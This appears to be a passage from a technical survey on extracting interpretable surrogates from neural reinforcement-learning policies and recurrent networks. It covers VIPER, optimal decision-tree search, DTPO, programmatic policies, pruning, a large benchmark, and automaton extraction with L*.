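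A similar calculation can use the states the teacher visits and the surrogate's Q-values instead. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* uses it to check logic programs extracted from a network. With later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, the standard worst-case bound exceeds the largest possible loss once the two policies disagree in more than 1% of visited states. Adding up the actual loss at each disagreement gave a bound that was tighter by a median factor of about 13,700 and informative in all fifteen repetitions. However, the calculation went through all 16,944 states of a small key-and-door task, and going through every state is impossible for most control problems.

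### A chain where agreement misleads

Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which one of two policies agrees more with the teacher but performs much worse. The states form a chain numbered from −k to k. With k = 9, there are 19 states and the horizon is T = 3(k + 1) = 30. The episode starts in state 0, and the policy can move left or right. State 9, at the right end, gives a reward slightly below 30, say 29.5, and state −9, at the left end, gives nothing. In state −8, the policy can also move down, which leads to a reward of 30. The episode ends once the policy collects a reward or moves off the end of the chain.

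The teacher moves left to state −8, then goes down and collects 30. Suppose the only possible surrogates are one that always goes left and one that always goes right.

| | States visited | Disagreements with the teacher | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 to −9 | 1 of 10 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 to 9 | 9 of 10 | 29.5 |

The always-left policy makes a single mistake, in state −8, where it walks past the prize. The always-right policy disagrees with the teacher in every state from 0 to 8, where the teacher would turn round and walk back to the prize, and agrees only in state 9, where right is the only move available. The always-left policy therefore has 90% fidelity but earns nothing, while the always-right policy has 10% fidelity and earns over 98% of the teacher's return. A method that maximises fidelity would wrongly pick the always-left policy.

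The losses V − Q rank the two correctly. The loss is 30 for going left in state −8, 0.5 for going right in state 8, and 0 for going right in states 0 to 7, where the teacher could still get back to the prize in time.

Q-DAgger weights each state by its worst action, not the one the surrogate took, so the weights depend on whether the minimum over actions includes unavailable ones. In the example, choosing an unavailable action ends the episode with nothing. "Down" is unavailable in states 0 to 8, so including it gives all nine states a weight of 30. The always-right policy then has a total weighted error of 270, against 30 for always-left, which again ranks the two policies wrongly. If the minimum covers only available actions, the totals are 0.5 and 30, and the ranking is correct. The theorem that Bastani and colleagues prove about the chain is unaffected, because it uses the loss from the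 action actually taken. But anyone who applies the weights should leave out unavailable actions, because a single one could make every state look critical.

### VIPER step by step

VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction) adapts Q-DAgger to decision trees. It needs the teacher, the teacher's Q-function, and a simulator or other environment to run policies in. The user sets the number of rounds, N, and the number of episodes per round, M.

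1. Start with an empty dataset, and let the teacher be the current policy.
2. Run the current policy for M episodes, and label every state it reaches with the teacher's action.
3. Add these records to the dataset.
4. Draw a new training set from the dataset, choosing each record with a probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a).
5. Train a decision tree on the new training set with CART, and make it the current policy.
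6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are N trees, then return the one that performs best in validation.

Apart from step 4, this is DAgger with trees. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 cart-pole records show a fairly upright pole and have a weight of 1, while the other 50 show a pole about to fall and have a weight of 100. A tree that got only those 50 wrong would be 95% accurate on the original dataset. After resampling, the 50 critical records make up about 84% of the training set, so the same tree would be only about 16% accurate. CART is therefore likely to use its first tests on them. If every action in a state is equally good, the record has zero weight and drops out, so the tree doesn't use tests on a choice that doesn't matter.

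Weighting the records inside CART would have the same effect on average, but resampling works with any standard tree learner. CART builds a new tree from scratch in each round.

The weights are easy to compute when the teacher is a deep Q-network, which outputs a Q-value for every action. Many teachers output only a probability for each action, so Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of that probability as the Q-value. If a teacher gives three actions probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values is about 4.6. With 34%, 33% and 33%, it is about 0.03. This substitutes the teacher's confidence for how much the choice of action matters, but a network can learn to put nearly all its probability on one action even in states where another would do just as well.

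Step 6 is needed because the trees can differ a lot from round to round, and the last one may not be the best. The usual criterion is the return, so VIPER selects its final tree by task performance rather than fidelity.

When many trees are compared on noisy scores, the best score tends to overstate that tree's true return. If 80 trees all had a true return of 150, and each measurement had a standard error of 10, the best score would be about 174 on average. The reported return should therefore come from fresh episodes. Vasic and colleagues trained many VIPER trees per task, re-ran the selected ones, and found that the results for cart-pole and Pong hardly changed.

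Neither bound applies to the trees that VIPER produces, because both theorems assume a learner with guarantees that no known method for decision trees provides. Bastani and colleagues describe their procedure as a heuristic. The theorem for Q-DAgger also requires a number of rounds that grows with the square of T times the largest weight. For cart-pole, where both are about 200, that is on the order of a billion rounds, whereas the Pong experiment used 80. The bounds are a good reason to weight states by how much a wrong action could lower the total reward, but the trees' performance has to be measured in experiments.

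### What the trees lost

Bastani and colleagues extracted trees for four tasks. Node counts include the leaves, so a tree with 769 nodes has 384 tests.

| Task | Teacher's return | Tree's return | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving right | 200.0 | 200.0 | 3 |
| Toy Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah (simulated running robot) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

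The first three trees matched their teachers, which already had the highest possible return. The cart-pole tree has one test and two leaves, so balancing the pole for 200 steps is evidently much simpler than the network's size suggests. The tree for the toy Pong game, in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent, also had a perfect score, but a formal check later found a starting position from which it could miss the ball.

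Half-cheetah's actions are continuous, so its tree predicts numbers instead of choosing from a list of actions. The tree's return was about 4% lower than the teacher's. It has 4,878 tests, too many for anyone to read as a whole, but a person can still follow a single decision through it.

The Atari Pong result depended on giving the tree a hand-built symbolic state, a short list of numbers extracted from the screen images. The list gave the position and speed of the ball, and the position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of the player's paddle. (The paper gives the number of features as seven but lists eight.) The teacher was a deep Q-network that played from the pixels. It only had to label states, so it could keep using the images while the tree was trained on the list.

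The tree and the code that finds the ball and the paddle thus replace the network. Together they earned the perfect score, but the node count includes only the tree. Such code is easy to write for Pong, which has a plain background and simple shapes. Finding objects in images from a car's camera would probably need another neural network, so the extraction would replace only the part that makes the decisions. Bastani and colleagues consider the restriction to symbolic inputs reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most proofs about a controller need a symbolic model of the environment anyway.

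They also ran DAgger on Pong with the same symbolic state, and this comparison gives the clearest evidence for the weights. They grew trees with maximum depths from 4 to 16 and recorded the smallest tree that reached each return. Returns in Pong range from −21 to 21.

| Return reached | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

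VIPER's trees were 4 to 27 times smaller. Bastani and colleagues think this is likely because VIPER prioritizes accuracy in critical states. The table also shows that VIPER needed six times as many nodes to reach 21 points as to reach 20, so someone who wants a readable policy might give up the last point. Even so, VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size, as *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out.

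Bastani and colleagues report returns but not fidelity. Vasic and colleagues measured both in their own runs of VIPER. On cart-pole, a tree of depth 6 earned the maximum return of 200 while agreeing with its teacher on 97% of actions, so the disagreements did not lower its return. On LunarLander, the best tree earned around 215, more than its teacher's 190.9. The tree could outperform its teacher because VIPER keeps whichever tree earns the most, and this teacher was far from optimal. But it was the best of many trees, so part of the gain may be luck.

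They also increased the maximum depth until performance stopped improving, which happened at depth 8 for cart-pole, 12 for Mountain Car (where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill), 15 for Acrobot, 20 for LunarLander and 30 for Pong. Bastani and colleagues got a perfect score on Pong with a maximum depth of 16, so these figures depend on the teacher and the set-up as well as the game.

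In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) ran VIPER with trees limited to depth 6 and teachers that output action probabilities. Averaged over three runs, the trees matched the teacher's perfect 500 on a longer version of cart-pole. They scored −97.1 on Mountain Car against the teacher's −98.6, a difference within the noise, and −67.8 on Acrobot against the teacher's −62.6. On LunarLander, where the trees of Vasic and colleagues had kept improving as their depth increased to 20, these shallower trees scored only 164 against the teacher's 283.

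## What to do when a small tree cannot hold the policy

The depth-6 trees for LunarLander were too small to hold the policy. Deeper trees do better, but a tree of depth 20 is about as hard to read as the network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) showed that small trees also do badly because VIPER makes poor use of the few tests they have.

### Tests spent on places the tree never reaches

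Frozen Lake is a grid of ice with holes in it. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach a goal, but it slips, so a move "up" takes it up, left or right with equal probability. Vos and Verwer solved a 12×12 version exactly and used the optimal policy as VIPER's teacher. They limited the trees to depth 3, which allows 7 tests and 8 leaves, and rescaled the returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal one scores 1. VIPER's tree scored 0.19, while the best tree of the same size they found scored 0.68.

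The optimal policy often passes through the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER's tree uses some of its leaves to copy the teacher's actions there. But with only eight leaves, the tree is too crude to get the agent to that side. The agent stays on the left, where the tree has too few leaves to steer it around the holes, and falls in.

VIPER also collects states from the tree's own runs, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the records from the teacher's runs stay in the dataset. The labels are a deeper problem, since they are computed as if the *teacher* will choose every later action. They may mark a step onto a narrow path between holes as the best move because the teacher can follow the path, even though the step is terrible for a tree that can't.

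*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) describes a small maze in which a less faithful tree is the better choice. The optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average to reach the exit, and the smallest tree that reproduces it has depth 4. A tree of depth 2 can reach the exit in 13.3 steps. It keeps away from an awkward corner and acts suboptimally inside it. A method that rewards agreement with the optimal policy does not favor that tree.

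Vos and Verwer compared depth-3 trees on 13 small tasks. Six of them show the range of results:

| Task | States | VIPER's tree | Best tree found in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake 4×4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen Lake 12×12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

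The XOR result is weak evidence about imitation, because VIPER grows its trees with CART, a greedy learner, and greedy learners fail on XOR whatever the labels are. Over all 13 tasks, VIPER did worse on eight, tied on three and did better on two. In eight of the tasks, a tree with 7 tests came close to the unrestricted optimum. In a 3D navigation task, a tree that copied the optimal policy exactly needed 68 tests, but a tree with 7 tests earned the same return.

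### Letting a solver look for the best small tree

Vos and Verwer found their trees by writing the problem as an integer program and running a general-purpose solver on it. An integer program consists of variables, some of which can only be 0 or 1, linear constraints, and a quantity to maximise.

One group of variables describes the tree. Each test has a 0/1 variable for every possible pair of feature and threshold, and exactly one of them must be 1. Each leaf has a 0/1 variable for every action, again with exactly one equal to 1. The other variables describe what happens when the policy runs. Let x(s, a) be the number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by a factor γ per step. The program then maximises

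$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s',a)\,x(s',a),$$

where R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, $p_0(s)$ the probability of starting in s, and P the probability of moving from s′ to s. The constraint is bookkeeping: the policy leaves a state as often as it starts there or arrives there. A last set of constraints ties the two groups together, by forcing x(s, a) to zero unless the tree chooses a in s.

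This formulation avoids the waste. A state that the tree never reaches has x = 0 and adds nothing to the total, so using a test on it doesn't improve the result. The solver also keeps an upper bound on the total that any tree of that size could achieve. When its best tree reaches that bound, the solver has proved the tree optimal.

The program needs constraints for every state, and every transition probability has to be known. The 12×12 lake needs 2,360 variables and 6,495 constraints, and tic-tac-toe needs 61,239 and 218,175. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with these numbers. The solver needed about two seconds for the 4×4 lake, but in two hours it proved optimality on only seven of the 13 tasks. The 12×12 lake was not among them, so a depth-3 tree better than 0.68 may exist. Cart-pole and LunarLander have continuous states, so the method can't handle them without first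 dividing the states into a finite grid.

Andriushchenko and colleagues made the search faster by ruling out whole families of trees at once. Their tool, DTPAYNT, starts with the family of all trees of a given depth and works as follows:

1. For each state, find the actions that at least one tree in the family can take. Compute the best policy that uses only those actions, ignoring the requirement that it be a tree.
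2. If that policy is no better than the best tree so far, discard the family, since none of its trees can be better either.
3. Otherwise, ask a logic solver whether some tree in the family represents the policy. If one does, record it as the new best tree.
4. If none does, the solver returns a few states whose actions no single tree in the family can produce together. Use them to choose a test or leaf on which to split the family in two, and repeat the steps for each half.

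The comparison of DTPAYNT with the integer program covered 21 tasks, with trees of depth up to 8 and a limit of 20 minutes. On small tasks the results were similar, though the integer program found slightly better trees for the 12×12 lake. On larger tasks, with up to 10,000 states, the integer program was not better at any depth. For a model of a consensus protocol (a procedure by which computers agree on a value), DTPAYNT found a tree with 10 tests that scored 0.93. A tree that copied the optimal policy exactly was 38 times as large.

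Some of the reduction in tree size comes from a rule that the policy picks an available action at random when a leaf names one that is unavailable in the current state. Under this rule, a tree with no tests was optimal for one model with a million states, while the exact copy had 393,000 nodes. That result mostly reflects how easy the model is. DTPAYNT still needs a complete description of the environment, and within 20 minutes it found no tree of depth 8 or less that came close to the optimum on the 12×12 lake.

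### Training the tree on return

If a simulator is all there is, one can still drop the copying and train the tree on its own return. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a method called DTPO. It borrows from policy-gradient training, in which a network plays, estimates which of its actions turned out better than expected, and shifts its weights slightly towards those. The tests in a tree can't shift slightly, so DTPO grows a new tree in every round:

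1. Start with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
2. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps, and estimate how much better or worse each action was than the tree's average, using a small neural network that predicts returns.
3. For every state visited, calculate the action probabilities that a step in the improving direction would give.
4. Fit a new tree to those probabilities, and keep it if it improves the training objective.
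5. Every ten rounds, test a version in which each leaf always takes its most probable action. After 1,500 rounds, return the best version.

The neural network only helps with training and plays no part in the final policy. Since DTPO has no teacher, it isn't strictly extraction.

With at most 16 leaves, DTPO had the higher average return on seven of 17 tasks and VIPER on the other ten, though some differences were tiny. Returns in this table are on each task's own scale.

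| Task | VIPER's teacher | VIPER's tree | DTPO's tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D navigation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.3 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Pendulum | −154 | −207 | −628 |
| Cart-pole, starting with the pole hanging down | 599 | 444 | 414 |
| Frozen Lake 12×12 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

On the first two tasks, VIPER's tree failed because its teacher had failed. Tic-tac-toe is better evidence against copying. The teacher was nearly perfect, but the tree that copied it lost about a third of the return, while a tree of the same size trained directly lost much less.

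The result was reversed on the 12×12 lake. VIPER's tree had 16 leaves there, where the earlier trees had eight, and it almost matched its teacher, which had learned by trial and error and was not optimal. So the wasted tests matter most when the tree is far too small, and a few more leaves may be a simpler fix than a new algorithm. DTPO did badly on this lake because the reward comes only at the goal, and a policy that rarely reaches it has little to learn from. A neural network trained by policy gradients also did badly, scoring 0.01.

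Vos and Verwer also varied the size of the tree. Four leaves were enough for a near-optimal policy on cart-pole, and 16 were enough on the pendulum. For the version of cart-pole that starts with the pole hanging down, they give 64 leaves in one part of the paper and at least 128 in another.

### Richer tests and richer leaves

A small tree can also represent a more complex policy if each test is more expressive. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) keeps VIPER's loop but gives CART the difference between every pair of original features as extra features. One test in a Pong tree can then determine whether the paddle is above the ball. The paper's method, INTERPRETER, then writes the tree out as nested if-else statements in Python.

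The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and the 172 features of the Atari game Seaquest form 14,706, which was too many for the computer's memory. Removing features that never change, such as the horizontal position of the paddles in Pong, cut Seaquest to 54 features and 1,431 pairs.

With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games and came close on the other two, using the positions of the objects on the screen as input. No axis-aligned tree got close to the teachers' average on these games, even with many nodes. On the simulated robots, INTERPRETER matched the teacher on the half-cheetah and the swimmer but could not control the walker or the hopper.

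Tennis was one of the difficult games because the player changes ends and needs a different strategy on each side of the net. Kohler and colleagues extracted two 32-node programs, one for each side, and added a line that chooses between them. The pair outperformed a single 64-node program.

Their results also weaken the case for VIPER's weights. Bastani and colleagues got much smaller Pong trees with the weights than without them. Kohler and colleagues repeated the comparison on the standard Atari version and found that, for a given number of nodes, trees trained with and without the weights did about equally well. They suggest the results may differ because their teachers' Q-values were poor, because of the richer tests, or because it matters whether one limits the number of leaves or the depth.

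Testing the difference between two features works well when both are positions on the same screen, but can be odd otherwise. INTERPRETER's program for fertilising maize reproduces a human expert's rule on every decision with five tests, but a farmer would still want it rewritten, because two of the tests subtract the number of days since planting from a quantity of nitrogen.

The programs are easy to change, whereas a network has to be retrained. Seaquest rewards shooting enemies but not rescuing divers, so the teacher never learned to bring divers to the surface. Adding one line that sends the submarine up whenever it has a diver on board raised the share of games with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%.

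**Linear policies.** One can also drop the tree altogether and use a weighted sum of the features for each action, choosing the action with the highest sum. A linear policy has little capacity, so it matters even more which of the teacher's decisions it copies. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, start from a lower bound on the surrogate's return:

$$\text{return}_S - \text{return}_T \ \ge\ \bar{A} - \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,D^2.$$

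Here $\bar{A}$ is the average of Q − V for the surrogate's actions in the states the teacher visits, which is VIPER's loss with the sign reversed, and D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. Training raises $\bar{A}$ and keeps the policies close. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no return can exceed 100, but the factor before D² is 495,000, so the bound is uninformative once D passes about 0.014. The bound explains the form of the training objective but does not guarantee anything about the result. In the experiments, the second term had a weight such as 0.01.

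The method needs only one batch of recorded episodes, whereas DAgger and VIPER query the teacher again in every round. On a pole-balancing task with 100 possible forces, the linear policy came close to its teacher with ten recorded episodes or fewer. Including $\bar{A}$ gave a higher and steadier return than copying alone. On Mountain Car, where small mistakes do little harm, copying alone was enough. The Mountain Car policy has two features and 50 actions, so it has 100 weights plus constants.

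The most readable result was a linear policy distilled from a trading agent whose inputs were prices, volumes and times from an order book. (This teacher was an ensemble of trees, not a neural network.) Two of the policy's weights stood out after training, and together they amount to one rule: buy if the volume of the best bids exceeds that of the best offers, and otherwise sell. Dispoto and colleagues describe the linear policy's profits as satisfactory next to the teacher's, but they publish only curves, without numbers. The simulation had no transaction costs, which would probably make a rule that trades at every step look much worse.

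**Different linear policies in different places.** *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the states into cells, each with a centre point and its own linear function. A state belongs to the cell with the nearest centre. The method starts with a single cell and fits its function to the teacher's actions. It then finds states that are far from the centre and where the teacher's Q-function gives the linear function's action a low value, clusters them, puts new centres there, and refits.

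| Task | Teacher's return | Surrogate's return | Linear functions | With randomly placed centres: return, functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4, 6.4 |
| Mountain Car (continuous) | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9, 14.4 |
| LunarLander (continuous) | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8, 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1, 363.8 |

These are averages over 20 runs. On the last three tasks, placing the centres with the Q-function took between a third and two fifths as many functions as random placement, with little or no loss of return. Using V − Q might work better still. A low Q-value can mean either that the copied action is bad or that every action in that state would do poorly, and in the second case a new cell is wasted.

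A three-cell version for Mountain Car is short enough to check by hand. In the cell at the bottom of the valley, the force on the car is

force = −1.846 × position + 39.945 × speed − 1.567.

When the car is at rest at position −0.573, that gives a force of −0.51, which pushes it left. If the car is rolling right at 0.02, the force is +0.29. The policy thus backs the car up the left slope first and then pushes in the direction of motion to gain speed. In the cell near the top of the right slope, the force is 1.

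The walker's policy has 24 input features and controls four joints, so each cell's linear function has 100 numbers and its centre has 24 more. The 117 cells have about 14,500 numbers in total, so the policy is no easier to read than a small network, and it still lost more than a quarter of the return.

### Searching for a short program near the teacher

Control engineers rarely use trees. They mostly write controllers that add up a multiple of the current error, a multiple of the accumulated error and a multiple of its rate of change (a PID controller), and switch between a few of these with if-statements. Verma and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (PIRL), searched for policies in a small programming language of this kind. A person first supplies a template that limits the shape of the program. The search then goes through these steps:

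1. Train a neural network on the task as the teacher.
2. Find a first program that fits the template and acts roughly like the teacher.
3. Generate variants of the program, for instance by changing an operation, and tune the constants of each to bring its actions as close as possible to the teacher's.
4. Keep the closest variant, run it, and add the states it reaches, with the teacher's actions, to the data.
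5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the return stops improving.

Almost all programs in such a language are useless as policies, so a search that used only the return would have nothing to guide it. Measuring distance from the teacher guides the search by giving every program a graded score.

Kohler and colleagues count PIRL among the methods tested only on toy problems, which seems harsh, since its main test was a car-racing simulator. Its programs were a few lines long and had slower lap times than the network, but they steered more smoothly and could drive on some unfamiliar tracks where the network crashed.

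PIRL has the same weakness that VIPER showed on the frozen lake. If no program in the language comes close to the teacher, the nearest one can still drive badly. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (PROPEL; Verma et al., 2019) addresses this by changing the teacher too. PROPEL starts from a program, adds a neural network that corrects the program's actions, and trains the combination on the return for a while. It then finds the program that best imitates the combination and repeats the process from that program. Because the teacher starts each round as a program, it never gets far from what the language can express. In three continuous control domains, PROPEL's programs clearly outperformed PIRL's.

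### Pruning after extraction

Another option is to extract a tree that is too large and then prune it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) starts with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Its main method runs the tree, counts how often each node is visited, and removes a batch of the least-visited nodes. If the return then drops too far, it undoes the removal and tries removing each half of the batch separately, to find the rarely visited nodes that matter. It also merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action.

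The visit counts come from the tree's own runs, so pruning by them removes the kind of node that VIPER wasted on the right-hand side of the lake. But it doesn't reuse those nodes or move the remaining tests, which an optimised tree of the same size would have in different places.

On continuous LunarLander the teacher earned 262 and pruning went like this:

| Leaves | Return (± spread) | Share of the teacher's return |
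|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
| 33 | 194.1 ± 119.0 | 73.7% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |

The 32-leaf tree is worth rerunning on fresh episodes before relying on its result. It has a thirtieth of the leaves and gives up only 11 points of the teacher's return, but the trees with 31 and 33 leaves earned 168 and 194, and the spread is very large in every row.

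Pruning can't recover performance that the large tree lacked. In Ringer and Tokic's study, trees with 1,024 leaves matched their teachers on Mountain Car and the swimmer (355 against 355), but earned only 5,023 against the teacher's 8,898 on half-cheetah and 1,815 against 3,917 on the walker. The half-cheetah result is hard to reconcile with INTERPRETER's success there, because both studies took teachers from the same public collection. Ringer and Tokic describe fitting a standard tree and don't mention the difference tests that INTERPRETER used, which may explain the discrepancy.

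DTPAYNT can also shrink large trees, by replacing one branch at a time with the best smaller branch it can find. For a network protocol with 1.5 million states, it cut a tree from 236 tests to 22 in half an hour, losing about 1% of the optimal value. For a harder version of the consensus protocol, it only cut the tree from 841 tests to 452. Because it searches for new tests, it can use the space it frees, but it again needs the full model of the environment.

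### Forty thousand distilled policies

These studies used different tasks, teachers and ways of counting size. In 2025, Kohler and colleagues tried to compare the alternatives under the same conditions by distilling about 40,000 policies: 35,000 for classic control tasks such as cart-pole, 5,000 for robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and 400 for Atari games with object positions as input. The surrogates were linear policies, axis-aligned and oblique trees with 4 to 128 nodes, and neural networks with two layers of 2 to 16 units.

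Plain copying of the teacher's recorded actions did worse than DAgger on classic control and on the robots, and wasn't tested on Atari. On classic control the surrogates almost always matched the teacher. On the robots and the Atari games, even the best imitation method produced surrogates that on average did worse than the teacher. That average includes 4-node trees and networks with two units per layer, so it doesn't contradict INTERPRETER's results with 64 nodes, but it does show that a small surrogate picked without care will probably do worse than its teacher.

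Their two measures of readability, code length in bytes and running time per decision, only make sense if all the policies have the same form. A program that loads a policy from a library and calls its "predict" function is equally long whether the policy has ten parameters or ten thousand, and the library may use fast array operations that no reader could follow. Measured that way, policies of one type came out almost equally simple whatever their size. So Kohler and colleagues wrote out each policy as plain Python with one operation after another. The linear policy for Mountain Car becomes three lines that each compute a score, such as

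0.969 × position − 30.830 × speed + 0.575

for pushing left, and a few if-statements that pick the highest. At position −0.5 the policy pushes right if the car is at rest, and left if it is already rolling left at 0.02. The method has trouble with programs that contain loops, because the length of the written-out code would change from one state to the next.

No type of surrogate was best in every environment. A small neural network gave the best balance between return and simplicity for LunarLander, and a tree did for Pong, whether simplicity was measured by running time or by size in bytes. The number of state features was the strongest predictor of how simple a good policy could be. It accounted for 81% of the importance in a model predicting running time and 36% in one predicting bytes. Some surrogates solved Pong, which has 20 features, and half-cheetah, which has 17, but the threshold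 for solving half-cheetah was a return of 3,000, about a third of what the teacher earned in Ringer and Tokic's study. No surrogate reached the threshold for Seaquest, which has 180 features in this version.

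## Turning a recurrent network into a Python program

The policies in the last two sections choose an action from the current state alone. A *recurrent neural network* also has a memory. It reads a sequence one item at a time and carries along a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, which it updates at every step:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is the i-th input, $y_i$ is the output, and f and g are small feedforward networks or single layers. The output can depend on much earlier inputs, so the surrogate needs its own memory, which a tree that takes only the current input lacks.

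### Hidden states as the states of a machine

The simplest surrogate with a memory is a *finite-state machine*, or automaton. It has finitely many states and a table that gives the next state and the output for each combination of current state and input. Suppose the task is to report, after each bit in a list, whether the number of ones so far is odd. Two states, "even" and "odd", are enough. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged.

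A recurrent network that reads symbols from a finite alphabet is similar to a finite-state machine. If its inputs are lists of up to ten bits, there are only 2,047 possible histories, counting the empty one, so the network can reach at most 2,047 hidden states, and a table could list them all. Most would be near duplicates. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks trained on parity, the task of deciding whether a list has an even or odd number of 1s. It creates one state for each history, then merges histories whose hidden states have become indistinguishable. A network that has learned parity properly needs only two states, one for even and one for odd.

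The number of hidden states may grow without end on inputs of unlimited length. But Casey proved in 1996 that if a finite-state machine can do the task and the network has learned it robustly, the network's hidden states must be organised in the same way as the machine's (cited in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, 2026).

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned this into a procedure for networks that accept or reject strings of symbols:

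1. Cut the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. With N units, this divides the space of hidden states into $q^N$ cells.
2. Start in the cell that contains the initial hidden state. Feed the network each possible symbol and record which cell it moves to.
3. Do the same from every new cell, letting the first hidden state that reached the cell stand for all the others in it. Stop when no new cells turn up.
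4. Merge redundant states with a standard minimisation algorithm.

In one example, a network with two hidden units had to accept exactly the bit strings without three 0s in a row. With q = 3 there were nine cells, and the search visited six. Four states are enough for this language: one each for strings that currently end in no, one or two 0s, and one for strings that already contain 000.

Different values of q can give different automata from the same network. Omlin and Giles recommend the smallest q whose automaton classifies all the training strings correctly. They tested this on a language that a ten-state automaton recognises, with 25 networks of eight hidden units for each size of training set. These are the average error rates on random strings of 1,000 symbols:

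| Training strings | Network's error | Extracted automaton's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% |

The automaton was more accurate than the network in every row. A network's hidden state drifts a little at each step, and after hundreds of steps it can end up in the wrong cluster. An automaton has no values between its states, so it can't drift. Since there are only two classes, the first row means that the automaton and the network disagreed on about 4.6% of the strings, and that the automaton was right on nearly all of those.

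The method doesn't scale because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. A network with 50 units has about $10^{15}$ cells even at q = 2. When other researchers later tried it on networks of that size and larger, it did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the unfinished automata often had more than 60,000 states.

Clustering the hidden states avoids the grid. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* recently revived this approach for machines that output strings. Its method collects hidden states from training strings and invented ones, clusters them, and takes the most common transition out of each cluster for each symbol. If members of a cluster lead to different next states, the method splits the cluster.

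### Exact learning with queries and counterexamples

Another method builds the automaton from the network's answers to queries. It uses L*, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987. L* needs a source that can answer two kinds of query. A *membership query* asks whether a given string belongs to the language. An *equivalence query* asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, requests a counterexample, which is a string the automaton gets wrong.

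L* assumes that two strings lead to the same state until some continuation separates them. For the language without 000, it starts with a single state that accepts everything, since the empty string, 0 and 1 are all in the language. The counterexample 000 leads it to try longer continuations:

| String so far | Accepted as it is | Accepted after adding 0 | Accepted after adding 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
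| (empty) | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 | yes | yes | no |
| 00 | yes | no | no |
| 000 | no | no | no |

The four rows differ, so the automaton needs four states.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, learned an automaton by using a trained recurrent network to answer queries. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string, but equivalence queries are hard because nobody can run it on every string. Testing random strings would eventually find a difference between the network and the automaton, but this can take very long when the automaton is nearly right.

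Their solution is to build a second, cruder machine from the hidden states and compare it with the one that L* proposes. At first, all hidden states share one cell.

1. Explore both machines in parallel, and run the network on each string along the way. If the network and the proposed automaton classify a string differently, give that string to L* as a counterexample.
2. If one cell turns out to correspond to two different states of the automaton, find a continuation that separates those two states. Add it to the strings that led there, and run the network on the results.
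3. If the automaton got any of these strings wrong, there is a new counterexample. Otherwise the cell contains hidden states that behave differently, so split it and start the comparison again.
4. Stop when the two machines agree or the time is up, and return the latest automaton from L*.

The network classifies every counterexample, so none of them can be false. However, the final agreement doesn't prove that the automaton matches the network, because the two machines being compared could both differ from the network in the same way. In one experiment, the procedure stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

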